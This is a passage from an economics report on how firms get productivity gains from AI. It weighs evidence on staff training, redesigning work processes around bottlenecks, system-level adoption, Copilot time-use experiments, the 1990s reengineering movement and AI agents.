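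Other employees have to learn different work. Suppose an AI tool saves ten claims handlers a tenth of their time. The insurer has gained the equivalent of one full-time handler, but its output stays the same until they use those hours for other work. A handler who moves to investigating suspected fraud needs training in evidence and the law, which may include little about AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that 85 percent of Danish chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. The earnings of users who changed occupation between November 2022 and December 2024 grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots may explain little of the difference.

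### Which workforces adopt which kind of AI

Pulito and colleagues found that Danish firms with more university graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) were more likely to use older types of AI, such as machine learning and machine vision, while firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. This may be because the older types need people who can build and adjust a model, whereas chatbots mostly help people whose work is writing and analysis.

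The STEM result is the less certain of the two because it loses statistical significance once the researchers control for the shares of women and immigrants in the workforce. Firms with many STEM graduates tend to employ fewer women, so the data cannot fully separate the two characteristics. However, the STEM share predicted use of the older types when a computer selected the best predictors from a long list. It mattered in manufacturing and in knowledge-intensive business services, but not in trade and transport.

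Official registers recorded each firm's workforce in 2022, and the surveys asked about AI in 2023 and 2024. Firms that first adopted AI after 2022 therefore cannot have hired these graduates because of it. But the surveys did not record when a firm began using AI, so some firms may have had both the tools and the graduates by 2022.

Among firms already using the older types, those that paid 10 percent higher hourly wages used about 0.15 more advanced technologies, while the mix of degrees did not predict how many a firm used. Specialists may matter most when a firm starts using advanced technologies, and a generally capable workforce when it adopts more. However, high wages may simply reflect a firm's success.

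In French data from 2018, firms that trained staff in ICT were more likely to buy AI, while firms that employed ICT specialists were more likely to develop their own.

A specialist on staff may build up knowledge of the firm as well as provide a working tool. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, trace productivity gains from AI to jobs that require AI skills and also build "organization capital", lasting knowledge of how to produce efficiently in a particular firm. They measure it from workers' job descriptions. At the bottling plant, an engineer might learn over two years which vibrations mean a worn bearing and which mean that the line has switched to a thicker syrup. A consultant who installs the model and leaves after a month would not have time to learn this. If this is how the gains arise, a firm should hire its own specialist for tools that need constant adjustment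 and buy in help for the rest.

### Training and encouragement in Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard provide the best evidence on ordinary users. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations with many tasks that chatbots can speed up, including accountants and teachers. They asked whether employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot or offered training. They then compared similar workers in the same occupation.

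| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose from 7 percent with no support to 18 percent with encouragement alone and 28 percent with all three measures. Humlum and Vestergaard see a pattern consistent with complementarity, but the table's figures do not meet the test given earlier. Adding the separate increases of 16, 28 and 35 percentage points to the share of workers who used chatbots with no support gives 120 percent, well above the actual 93. Because that share cannot exceed 100 percent, the figures would have failed the test even if the three measures strongly reinforced one another.

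Users also reported greater benefits where employers encouraged them to use chatbots. Those who got training or a company chatbot without encouragement reported smaller gains. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that many of the training courses aimed to prevent misuse, and they found that trained workers were especially likely to have new tasks in AI ethics and compliance.

The content of the courses is the more likely explanation for this result, but selection could also produce it. Training may bring in users who save less time, which lowers the average. Suppose 41 of 100 workers use a chatbot and save 30 minutes a day each. If a course brings in 28 more who save 10 minutes each, the average saving falls from 30 to 22 minutes, although the total rises from 1,230 to 1,510 minutes. However, encouragement brought in even more new users than training did, and reported gains were higher. A manager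 who wants higher output should therefore check whether the firm's AI course teaches anything besides the rules.

An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), estimated the average time saved at 2.8 percent of working hours, or about one hour in a 37-hour week. It also found that the gap in chatbot use between men and women shrank from 11.9 to 5 percentage points where employers encouraged use, and training was particularly effective at narrowing such gaps.

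Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, tax records showed no effect on users' earnings or hours, even where employers offered all three kinds of support. The newer version of the paper rules out average effects above 2 percent. Pay doesn't measure productivity, though, and the researchers could not check whether workplaces that trained their staff produced more, because they had company accounts only up to 2022.

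### What trials of AI training have found

Employers and consultants often cite much simpler comparisons of trained and untrained workers, which can overstate the effect of training because employers tend to train people whose work suits AI and enthusiasts sign up first. HR Dive reports a survey of 3,000 employees by the London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti, in which 93 percent of those with AI training used AI at work, compared with 57 percent of those without. The OECD's *Making AI work* (2026) concludes that training "pays off" because trained workers are far more likely to report better performance and working conditions.

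*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a hospital that required staff to take a course before using Scout, a tool that searches patients' records. Four weeks after the hospital opened Scout to all 8,306 eligible accounts, 32 percent of account holders had finished the course, and 78 percent of those had used the tool, typically within two days of finishing. Clinicians who wanted Scout probably took the course to get it, so the 78 percent is weak evidence of what the course taught them. A required course can slow a rollout, since two-thirds of eligible staff had not completed this one by then.

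In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to three groups for an exam in which they had to spot the legal issues in a case. One group had no AI, a second could use a language model, and a third could use it after about ten minutes of training. The training raised use from 26 to 41 percent. Students with training scored 0.27 grade points higher than those with access alone, about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve results.

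The experiment had no group that received training without access to AI. This gap matters less than it would for training in general skills, because ten minutes on how to use a language model should add almost nothing for a student who cannot use one. If so, the 0.27 points also measure the interaction between access and training, which is unusually direct evidence that the two are complements.

However, the estimate is imprecise. The p-value of 0.027 implies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.5 grade points. If the training worked only by persuading an extra 15 percent of students to use the model, each of them would have had to gain 0.27 ÷ 0.15, or 1.8 grade points. That gain is hard to believe, so either the training also helped students who would have used the model anyway or chance inflated the result. An exam also doesn't show whether ten minutes of training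 would still matter to a lawyer after six months with the same tool.

In another experiment, reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants took a short self-directed course, and a randomly chosen group had access to generative AI. Those who were good at writing precise prompts and at filtering and checking the answers gained more from AI, whereas grades and prior knowledge did not predict the gain. This suggests that training should cover those skills, but the experiment measured them rather than assigning them at random, so it does not show how much teaching them would add.

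Employers can test training themselves by giving it to a random half of their staff first and comparing the two groups' work. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 388 employees of a large American retailer, who all had the same AI tool but received different guidance on working with it. The startup experiment mentioned earlier could not measure the value of technical training because both groups received the same lessons (*Harvard INSEAD AI Training Experiment*).

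### A 4 percent gain in European firms

The most relevant study of productivity itself is by Aldasoro and colleagues, who combined company accounts with a European Investment Bank survey of more than 12,000 non-financial firms, about 800 of them American. The survey counted firms as AI users if they used big data analytics or AI, which includes software much older than chatbots. By that measure, 45 percent of European firms with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 24 percent of those with 10 to 49.

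Aldasoro and colleagues used AI adoption by similar American firms as an instrument for adoption by European firms. For a French food company with 300 staff, for example, they looked for American food companies similar in size, investment, innovation, management and use of outside finance. If half of these used AI, the French company's predicted adoption was 50 percent, whether or not it used AI. The researchers argue that American firms work under different laws and policies, so their adoption reflects the technology rather than anything peculiar to Europe.

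With this instrument, AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average and did not reduce employment in the short run. Medium and large firms gained the most. AI users were also more innovative and paid higher wages.

One weakness of the instrument is that the researchers chose the American counterparts based on management quality and frequency of innovation, which affect productivity with or without AI. A well-managed French firm is matched with well-managed American firms, which probably use more AI, so its predicted adoption may partly reflect its own management. The estimate is sound only if the study's controls for sector, country, year and finances remove the direct effect of management and innovation on productivity. The American sample is also small, with about one firm for every 15 European ones.

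Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4 percent gain to capital deepening, partly because employment did not fall. Stable employment shows that firms did not raise output per worker by cutting staff, but it is equally consistent with higher total factor productivity. Using the formula given at the start and a capital weight of 0.3, a 4 percent gain from capital deepening would require about 13 percent more capital per worker, which would be a substantial investment for the firm.

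Other European results are weaker. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* finds that Irish firms' average gains after adopting AI between 2013 and 2024 were small, delayed and short-lived. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in productivity between euro area firms that use AI and those that don't, except in information technology and research. An average gain of 4 percent is possible, but not yet well established.

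### How much does training add to the gain from AI?

Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that an extra percentage point of spending on training amplified the effect of AI by 5.9 percent, and an extra point on software and data by 2.4 percent. Other accounts give the same numbers in percentage points. In that case, an extra point of spending on training would raise the gain from AI from 4 percent to 9.9 percent, rather than to about 4.2 percent.

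It is also unclear what the spending is a percentage of, but it is most likely total investment, because the survey asks firms how they divide their investment among areas such as machinery, software and data, and training. For a firm that invests €1 million a year, one percentage point would then be €10,000. A larger share for training also means a smaller share for something else, so the estimate may partly reflect what these firms spent less on.

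Even in percentage points, the figures could hold only for small changes. A firm that moved five percentage points of its investment to training would gain 33.5 percent from AI (4 + 5 × 5.9), far more than any firm could reasonably expect from a bigger training budget.

These interactions are weaker evidence than the 4 percent average because the instrument predicts only AI use, and firms chose their own training budgets. Some may have increased training because AI was already raising their productivity. The higher figure for training also does not show that training is a better investment than software and data, since the same bias could be larger for one than for the other. The paper's summary is fairly cautious, saying that such investments "can support" the benefits of AI.

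*Advanced Digital Technologies and Investment in Employee Training* (Wruuck, 2023), an older study of European, British and American firms, suggests the opposite. It found that advanced digital technologies and training were substitutes in production, and that firms tended to spend less on training per employee after adopting the technologies. The study covers more technologies than just AI and predates the spread of generative AI. A machine that guides its operator through each step may well reduce the need for training, while a chatbot that sometimes gives false answers increases it. The two results may both be right, but together they give no reason to expect that training in general raises the return to AI.

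### Do easier tools make training unnecessary?

Workers can instruct chatbots in ordinary language, and 41 percent of the Danish workers without any support from their employer had still used one. The least skilled often gain the most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. AI improved everyone's work, and people with less education gained substantially more. If workers can make these gains without a course, a firm may reasonably question whether it needs to offer one.

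Many employees also learn to use AI without a formal course. *Beyond Training* (2025) examines how American employees learn to use Microsoft's AI assistant through trial and error, their own exploration and conversations with colleagues. An hour a month in which employees show each other what has worked may therefore be better value than a formal course, and it costs little to update when the tool changes.

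This argument is strongest for lessons on how to phrase a request, which lose value as models get better at understanding vague ones, and weaker for training people to check AI's output. Cruces and colleagues conclude that differences in education still affect how well people use AI and how they perform without it. In Denmark, about 35 percent of the new tasks that workers traced to AI involved reviewing its output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26 percent or so involved fitting AI into the workplace. A claims handler can check a drafted decision only if she knows what the policy covers, which a course on chatbots won't teach her.

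Ordinary job training may also pay for itself without AI. *The effects of investment in education and training on productivity growth* (2026) finds that business spending on training raised labour productivity growth in a sample of 17 industries in 28 countries between 2010 and 2021. A firm that cuts this training because it has bought a chatbot would risk losing both the productivity gains and the people able to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

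### When trained workers leave

Employers may hesitate to pay for skills that staff can take to a competitor. Economists, following Gary Becker, distinguish general training, which is useful in many firms, from specific training, which is useful in only one. Most AI courses are general, whereas teaching staff which pump readings mean trouble at one bottling plant is specific. In a perfectly competitive labour market, general training raises a worker's pay by as much as it raises their output, so the employer has no reason to pay for it.

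In real labour markets, employers keep more of the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimate that workers received only 3 to 7 percent of their productivity gains from chatbots as higher pay. Small pay rises could lead trained staff to leave, but the newer version of the paper found no unusual change in departures at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, even where they also provided a company chatbot and training. These results cover only two years, and employers may compete more for specialists than for office workers who can use a chatbot.

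The effect of staff departures depends on what the training costs. Suppose a user's course costs £500, including working time, and brings in £350 a year, while training a specialist costs £25,000 and brings in £8,000 a year. If a share q of trained staff leaves at the end of each year, the total expected gain per person is the yearly gain divided by q. The table shows how long the firm takes to recover its costs.

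| Staff leaving each year | User's course | Specialist's training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 20% | 1.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 35% | 1.7 years | Never |

Staff departures and outdated skills can make training a specialist unprofitable, but they hardly affect the case for the short course. If 20 percent of specialists leave each year and the skills of those who stay lose 15 percent of their value, the expected gain shrinks by 32 percent a year, and the firm never quite recovers its £25,000.

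A firm can reduce this risk by training two people in stages, having them document how the systems connect, or sharing some of the gain with them as higher pay. In the example, a pay rise of £1,000 a year that cut specialists' departures from 35 to 20 percent would raise the total expected gain per person from about £22,900 to £35,000, after paying for the rise.

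## Redesigning the work process around AI

Even trained employees with a good tool depend on the colleagues who handle the work before and after them. Imagine an insurer that settles claims in three steps. Each day, drafters can write decisions on 40 claims, reviewers can check 25 and the payments team can release money for 30. The insurer has a long backlog, so the drafters never run out of work, but it settles only 25 claims a day because every claim has to go through review.

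The insurer then buys an AI tool that doubles drafting to 80 claims a day, but the insurer still settles only 25. The backlog of unreviewed drafts, which used to grow by 15 a day, now grows by 55. After 20 working days it has grown by 1,100 drafts, which would take the reviewers another 44 working days to clear. Factories have the same problem when partly finished goods queue between machines. The drafters could avoid adding to the backlog by stopping at 25 drafts a day, but then they would be idle for more than two-thirds of their time.

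If two drafters move to review, review capacity rises to 35, but output rises only to 30 because release is now the slowest step. The insurer gets the most output from its 16 employees by moving two more drafters, one to review and one to payments.

| | Drafting | Review | Release | Claims settled per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| AI tool for drafters | 80 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
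| Two drafters move to review | 60 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Two more drafters move | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Some of this gain has nothing to do with AI. Without the tool, six drafters, six reviewers and three people in payments could settle 30 claims a day, with one employee to spare. The tool alone adds nothing, moving staff alone adds 5 claims a day, and doing both adds 15. The joint gain is 10 claims more than the sum of the separate gains (40 + 25 − 25 − 30 = 10), so the two changes are complements by the test given earlier. An insurer that made both changes at once might credit AI with all 15 claims, although it could have gained 5 of them without buying the tool.

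When one person does the whole job, speeding up any step saves time. *Redesigning Workflows for AI* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of a job with ten equally long steps, where doubling the speed of one step cuts the total time by 5 percent. The saving is small, but the employee can use all of it, whereas the insurer gains nothing from faster drafting until it eases the bottleneck at review.

### How to redesign a process

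A redesign starts with a map of the tasks. The insurer could follow 50 claims from arrival to payment and record who worked on each one, for how long, and how long it waited between steps. It might find that a typical claim takes two hours of work and three weeks of waiting. The employees who handle the claims should help draw the map, because written procedures leave a lot out. *How to Move from AI Experimentation to AI Transformation* (Dutt, Rapoport and colleagues, 2026) argues that gains on single tasks often stall because the surrounding work depends on unwritten knowledge, manual handoffs and old software. It advises firms to focus on four or five important areas and to measure business results instead of "efficiency".

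The insurer next has to find the step that limits output. A long queue is a good clue, but a queue can also form because work arrives in batches, for example if the drafters send everything on Friday afternoon. A better test is to add some staff time to one step and see whether the insurer settles more claims. It has to repeat the test after every change, since easing the bottleneck at review made release the limiting step.

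Once managers know where time is short, they can reassign work by moving people or by combining two people's tasks. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on real product problems. They worked alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced proposals as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, researchers leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, while people with AI proposed a more balanced mix whatever their background.

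A firm could therefore let one person write a first proposal that used to pass between two departments. But in the experiment, AI mainly helped people produce better ideas, and human judgement still mattered in choosing among them. This supports combining the early steps while keeping the meeting at which managers pick a proposal.

Handoffs and checks between tasks often take more time than the tasks themselves. Nielsen describes FazeShift, a startup that handles accounts receivable, the money customers owe a firm. The usual process has eight steps, in which clerks copy figures between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website. A writing assistant would speed up only the clerk's last email. FazeShift instead had AI collect the figures, match the payments and send the emails, and left people to handle the cases the AI flagged.

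The insurer could treat review in the same way. Suppose the tool marks 40 percent of its drafts as doubtful and reviewers check only those. Their 25 reviews a day now cover about 62 claims, so review no longer limits output, and the insurer settles 30 claims a day without reassigning staff. Eighteen of those claims go out unreviewed. If 2 percent of them contain a mistake, the insurer makes one unchecked error roughly every three days. It has to decide whether settling five extra claims a day justifies those errors.

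Errors matter more in long automated sequences because each step builds on the last. If a process has eight steps that all have to be right, and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of cases finish without an error. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, only 66 percent do. Managers should know these rates for their own process before they remove a check.

A redesign can remove steps that exist only because of how people used to do the work. At many software companies, a product manager collects feedback and writes a specification, which then goes to a designer, an engineer and a tester in turn. Gamma, which makes presentation software, uses AI to spot patterns in how customers use the product and to generate new versions, so one product manager can release features that used to need a team. Gamma also had to add a step, in which someone writes tests to check whether the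 AI-generated versions are any better.

### A tool for one task or a change to the whole system

*Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) explains why some AI tools fit easily into a firm and others don't. An earlier draft, *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level* (2020), uses Amazon as an example. Amazon's recommendation engine changes what customers see, but the warehouses and drivers work as before, and a bad recommendation does almost no harm. If its predictions became accurate enough, Amazon could ship goods before customers ordered them. Delivery would then depend on the predictions, and Amazon would need a way to collect the goods people didn't want.

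The draft contains a model of a firm with K decisions. AI improves one of them by showing when the usual choice is wrong. Changing that choice brings a gain of α, but each of the other K − 1 decisions is worth an extra γ when it fits the first one. The people making those decisions expect the usual choice, and they know how to fit in with it with probability q. If they can't find out about a change in time, the firm does better to ignore the AI whenever

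α ≤ q × (K − 1) × γ.

Suppose a supermarket's buyer orders the same quantity of ice cream every week, and the warehouse, the drivers, the shop staff and the marketing team plan around it. One week, an AI forecast shows that a larger order would bring in an extra 10. Each of the four teams contributes 4 when its plans fit the order, which happens nine times in ten with the usual order. A surprise order gains 10 but loses the teams' expected contribution of 0.9 × 4 × 4, or 14.4, so the buyer should keep the usual order even though the forecast is correct.

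The supermarket could make its teams less dependent on the order. If a good fit were worth only 2 to each team, a surprise order would lose the supermarket 7.2 and the buyer could follow the forecast. But the supermarket would also earn 7.2 less in every ordinary week. Agrawal and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which loosely connected decisions make AI easier to adopt but sacrifice the benefits of working closely together.

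The supermarket can instead tell the other teams about the larger order in time. If each message costs 0.5 and one in ten gets lost, the four teams contribute about 11 after messaging costs. The order itself adds 10, so the supermarket earns 21, compared with 14.4 if it ignores the forecast. This changes the system, because the buyer has to decide earlier and the four teams have to plan week by week. The draft also describes cases in which closely connected firms gain the most from AI, because a reliable prediction lets everyone switch to the same new plan at once.

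The model doesn't show how common each case is. It can still help firms that are considering a tool to ask who else would have to change what they do if the tool's output changed every day.

### What employees can change on their own

A large experiment by Microsoft helps show how much AI can achieve when the work process stays the same. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. The firms kept to the random assignment for six months, and Microsoft's software recorded how the workers spent their time.

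Before the experiment, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours on average. Dillon and colleagues estimate that workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given access saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent. They answered about as many emails as before and gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email.

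The 3.6-hour estimate is probably somewhat too high. Dillon and colleagues used the random assignment as an instrument for regular use. The two results imply that access turned about 36 percent of workers into regular users (1.3 ÷ 3.6), and the method attributes the whole saving to them. If occasional users also saved a little time, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours. The 1.3-hour average doesn't depend on the assumption that only regular users saved time.

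Workers used Copilot most in meeting software, but their meetings took as long as before. They also did not complete more documents as main author. Documents with several authors took about 25 percent less time among regular users, but these estimates are imprecise because more than half of the workers rarely used Word.

Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations for why Copilot reduced the time people spent on email but not in meetings. The first is that anyone can change how they read their own inbox, but shortening a meeting takes the agreement of everyone in it. The second is that Copilot may have made meetings more useful, so people moved other work into them and used up the time saved. The researchers prefer the first explanation, partly because time in recurring meetings didn't change either. However, the companion study *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) found as many firms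 with a significant fall in meeting time as with a significant rise, so an average change of zero may hide real changes in both directions.

If coordination is the obstacle, meetings should change more in teams where many people have Copilot. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference, but the test was weak because few teams had many users. Even in the half of the sample whose close colleagues were most likely to have Copilot, only 37 percent of those colleagues had it on average. A better experiment would give Copilot to whole teams and ask some of them to agree on new rules for meetings.

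Workers with access used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75 percent at the firm with the highest. A worker's employer predicted their use better than their industry or how they had worked before. Differences in training or management may explain this, but the researchers had no data on either. They also didn't measure productivity, so the experiment shows that workers spent less time on email, but not whether firms produced more with the hours saved. Current tools are much better than the Copilot of 2023, but a better summary still doesn't let one worker shorten a meeting that colleagues expect to last an hour.

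### An experiment with 515 startups

The best evidence on redesign comes from firms whose founders could change everything at once. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) report a field experiment with 515 young, fast-growing startups in an online programme of the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025. They studied what they call the "mapping problem", the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process.

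In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau describes an experiment with 515 startups. All of them received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and software, and a three-hour technical class every week. The researchers randomly assigned 255 to a weekly one-hour workshop on how other companies, such as FazeShift and Gamma, had reorganised around AI. The other 260 spent that hour on standard entrepreneurship lessons, such as how to define a customer or test an idea. The two groups therefore differed only in what they were taught during that hour.

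| Outcome | Startups shown how others reorganised, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more (8.8 compared with 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital wanted | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The additional uses were mostly in product development and strategy, while both groups used AI about equally for research and writing. The extra tasks were internal, such as writing code and building financial models, and startups in the workshop group didn't hold more meetings with customers or investors. This fits the idea that these startups eased a limit on production, as the insurer did by moving staff to review.

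Nearly doubling average revenue is a surprisingly large effect for workshops that took one hour a week, but the average is a poor guide to what a typical startup gained or could expect to gain. Revenue among young companies is very skewed, and the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose 90 of 100 startups earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $20,000 each. If the top ten earned $46,000 each instead, the group's total revenue would be 1.9 times as high, even though the other 90 earned no more than before.

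*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that automated bid preparation, including compliance checks and pricing, without hiring technical staff. It went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme, with four paying customers. With amounts this small, a few contracts can make a large difference.

The researchers registered their plans before the results came in, which limits how far they could choose flattering outcomes afterwards. The registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), lists the main outcomes as the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the startup still exists six months after the programme. The most famous result concerns revenue, a secondary outcome that the experiment was not mainly designed to test. The working paper came out in March 2026, less than six months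 after the workshops ended, which was too early to report on survival.

The fall in demand for capital is weaker evidence than it looks. Founders in the workshop group said they wanted to raise about $220,000 less than the other founders did, but one of the workshop's case studies was Ranger, a software-testing startup that used AI to put off raising money. Founders who had just studied Ranger may have named a smaller sum whether or not their own company had become cheaper to run. The number of AI uses has a similar problem, because the workshops encouraged founders to look for uses and the founders then reported how many they had found. Founders are less likely to exaggerate their customers and revenue by accident.

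Buteau also estimates that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26 percent. This mostly restates the main result, since 2.7 more uses at 26 percent each compound to about 1.9 times the revenue. The estimate is right only if the workshops raised revenue solely by increasing the number of uses, but they may also have changed which product a founder built or what it cost. A company that adds a tenth use has no reason to expect a 26 percent increase.

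In *The Mapping Problem*, thinkingaides points out that the study measured how many tasks the startups completed but not how well they did them or how often they made mistakes. Some of the new uses sound risky, such as having AI plan clinical trials without an expert to check the plan. It would probably take more than ten weeks for a startup to lose a customer over such an error.

Despite these doubts, the comparison rules out one explanation that surveys cannot. Every startup had AI, so the result can't come from better firms buying better tools. The control group also had enough tools and technical classes, so many of its members probably missed profitable uses because they didn't know where to look. But because no group lacked AI, the experiment doesn't test for complementarity.

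### Would an established firm gain as much?

Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, warns against treating the experiment's results as a forecast for established businesses, and this seems right. The median startup in the experiment had four people, and its founders could change how it worked over a weekend because they had no old software to replace and few customers to upset. A bank with 10,000 employees may find the same profitable use for AI in an afternoon but then need two years to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and move customers to the new process.

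Large firms also have some advantages. A bank that removes one unnecessary step from a million loan applications saves far more than a startup that does the same for 50 customers, though finding good uses for AI costs both firms about the same. An established firm also has records that show where work is delayed, while a startup may have no stable process to map. The large firm's gain could be larger in pounds but still much smaller as a share of revenue.

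Startups can also build AI into the product they sell, an option that most redesigns don't offer. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that startups built around AI are 25 percent smaller than other startups of the same age and industry, with fewer managers and entry-level workers as a share of staff, yet investors value them about as highly. They attribute much of this to AI inside the product. A startup that sells automated bookkeeping serves another customer without hiring another bookkeeper. An insurer that reorganises its claims department still sells insurance, so it should expect lower costs and faster payments, but not the growth of a new software company.

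### Business process reengineering in the 1990s

Large firms have tried radical redesign before. In a 1990 article in *Harvard Business Review*, the management writer Michael Hammer argued that companies were using computers to speed up processes they should have abolished. His best-known example was the department at Ford that paid suppliers in North America. It employed more than 500 people, who spent much of their time investigating mismatches between the order, the delivery note and the supplier's invoice. Ford first expected new computers to cut the staff by 20 percent.

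Ford was planning to automate the way it paid suppliers when its managers learned that Mazda, a smaller company, did the same work with five people. Ford then stopped using invoices. Its buyers entered each order in a shared database, and a clerk at the loading dock checked the delivery against it. If they matched, the computer paid the supplier. Ford cut the staff doing this work by 75 percent, far more than it had expected from automating the old process.

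Many companies followed, with much less success. In their 1993 book *Reengineering the Corporation*, Hammer and James Champy estimated that perhaps 50 to 70 percent of the organisations that tried reengineering failed to get the dramatic results they wanted. They called the estimate unscientific, and organisations that fell short may still have gained something. But Hammer and Champy were the method's two leading advocates and had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

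"Reengineering" soon became another word for mass layoffs. Employees who expect to lose their jobs have good reason not to explain how the work is really done, and without that information a redesign is based on an inaccurate picture of the work. Hammer later admitted that he had paid too little attention to people. In an interview about AI recorded in 2023 and published in UX Magazine's *Cheap prediction expensive change* (2026), Goldfarb says that the main barrier is often resistance inside the firm, more than the limits of the technology.

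Ford's success is therefore a good reason to ask whether a step is necessary, but a poor guide to what the average redesign will achieve. The insurer in the example only had to move four employees, and could have moved them back if output had fallen. A firm that can make its changes in reversible steps should try that before redesigning everything at once. It may still have to make a few changes together if each would lose money on its own.

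### Will AI agents make redesign unnecessary?

An AI agent can copy figures between two unconnected systems, read instructions written for people and ask a customer for a missing document. If agents take over this kind of work, firms may be able to skip much of the reorganisation that earlier technologies required. An agent that drafted and reviewed the insurer's claims could bring output to 30 claims a day without anyone changing jobs. If it also released the payments, the insurer could settle claims as fast as they arrived.

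An economic model by Demirer, Horton and colleagues gives this objection some support. In it, a small improvement in AI can make it worthwhile to reorganise a whole sequence of work. Suppose an agent carries out four steps and a person spends five minutes checking each one. Alternatively, the person spends ten minutes checking only the final result, and the agent repeats all four steps if anything is wrong. The agent's time costs almost nothing. The table shows the average checking time for each case.

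| Agent's success rate at each step | Check every step | Check only the final result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 26.7 minutes | 31.6 minutes |
| 90% | 22.2 minutes | 15.2 minutes |

The better agent saves 17 percent of the checking time if the firm keeps the old checks and 43 percent if it drops them. Better agents let firms simplify the process, but someone still has to notice that the old checks no longer make sense. Demirer similarly distinguishes the short run, in which jobs stay the same and AI saves time within them, from the long run, in which firms redesign jobs around AI.

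Software development is the most advanced test of redesigning work around AI. By early 2026, according to Nielsen, several leading software engineers had said that AI wrote better code than they did. Their work has become more like management, as they decide what the software should do, divide the job among AI agents and judge the results.

These are engineers' opinions, not measurements, and they support only part of the objection. Writing code is a single task, whereas firms usually have to reorganise for themselves the work of deciding what to do next and connecting the steps. In Nielsen's account, people still do that work.

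Faster coding also changes the work around it. If agents let each engineer produce ten times as much code, engineers who still read every line as carefully would have ten times as much to read, so the firm would need a new way to review code. Ten times as much code also wouldn't mean ten times as much useful software. Buteau argues that customer feedback then becomes the limit, and that firms have to reorganise to build and test several prototypes at once.

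Software development is also unusually easy to hand to an agent. The work is already on a computer, automatic tests catch many errors within minutes, and engineers can usually undo a bad change. By contrast, an insurer may not learn that it wrongly refused a claim until the customer complains months later.

The startup experiment gives more direct evidence, though for older models. The control group had the same AI software, including an agent from the company Manus, and took the same classes on building agents, but it still found fewer uses for AI and earned less than the treatment group. So access to agents was not enough in late 2025. This may change if founders can ask an agent to study their company and suggest where to use AI, since the workshops mostly supplied examples that a good model could find and adapt.

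Firms also have to decide how much work to delegate to AI. In a study by Colaiacovo and Koning, which Buteau describes in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, 199 founders of North American technology startups varied a lot in how much they were willing to delegate, even though many used AI heavily. If technology founders disagree this much, better agents alone won't settle the question for a hospital or a bank.

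Agents will probably do much of the technical integration, such as moving information between old systems. A firm planning a two-year project to connect its software should first check whether an agent can do the same job now. Agents are less likely to remove the need to reassign staff or change approval rules. A firm can test whether it still needs those changes by giving an agent a whole process and timing cases from start to finish. If an insurer finds that finished claims still wait three days for a signature, a better agent won't shorten that wait, and managers have to decide whether they need the signature.

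## Management practices and who makes decisions

The insurer whose finished claims wait three days for a signature can fix the delay only if someone measures it and someone has the authority to change the rule. Firms differ a lot in both respects. Economists study measurement by surveying firms about their structured management practices, the formal routines for monitoring production, setting targets and rewarding staff. They study authority by asking which decisions head office keeps for itself.

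### How surveys score management

Few managers would describe themselves as bad at their jobs, so surveys ask what their firm actually does. The British government's Management and Expectations Survey has 16 scored questions in four areas:

- Continuous improvement: does the firm only fix problems as they arise, or does it also change the process so that they don't recur?
- Key performance indicators (KPIs): how many measures does it track, such as claims settled per day, and how often do managers and staff review them?
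- Targets: how does it set goals, tell staff about them and link them to rewards?
- Employment practices: how does it promote people, train them and deal with poor performance?

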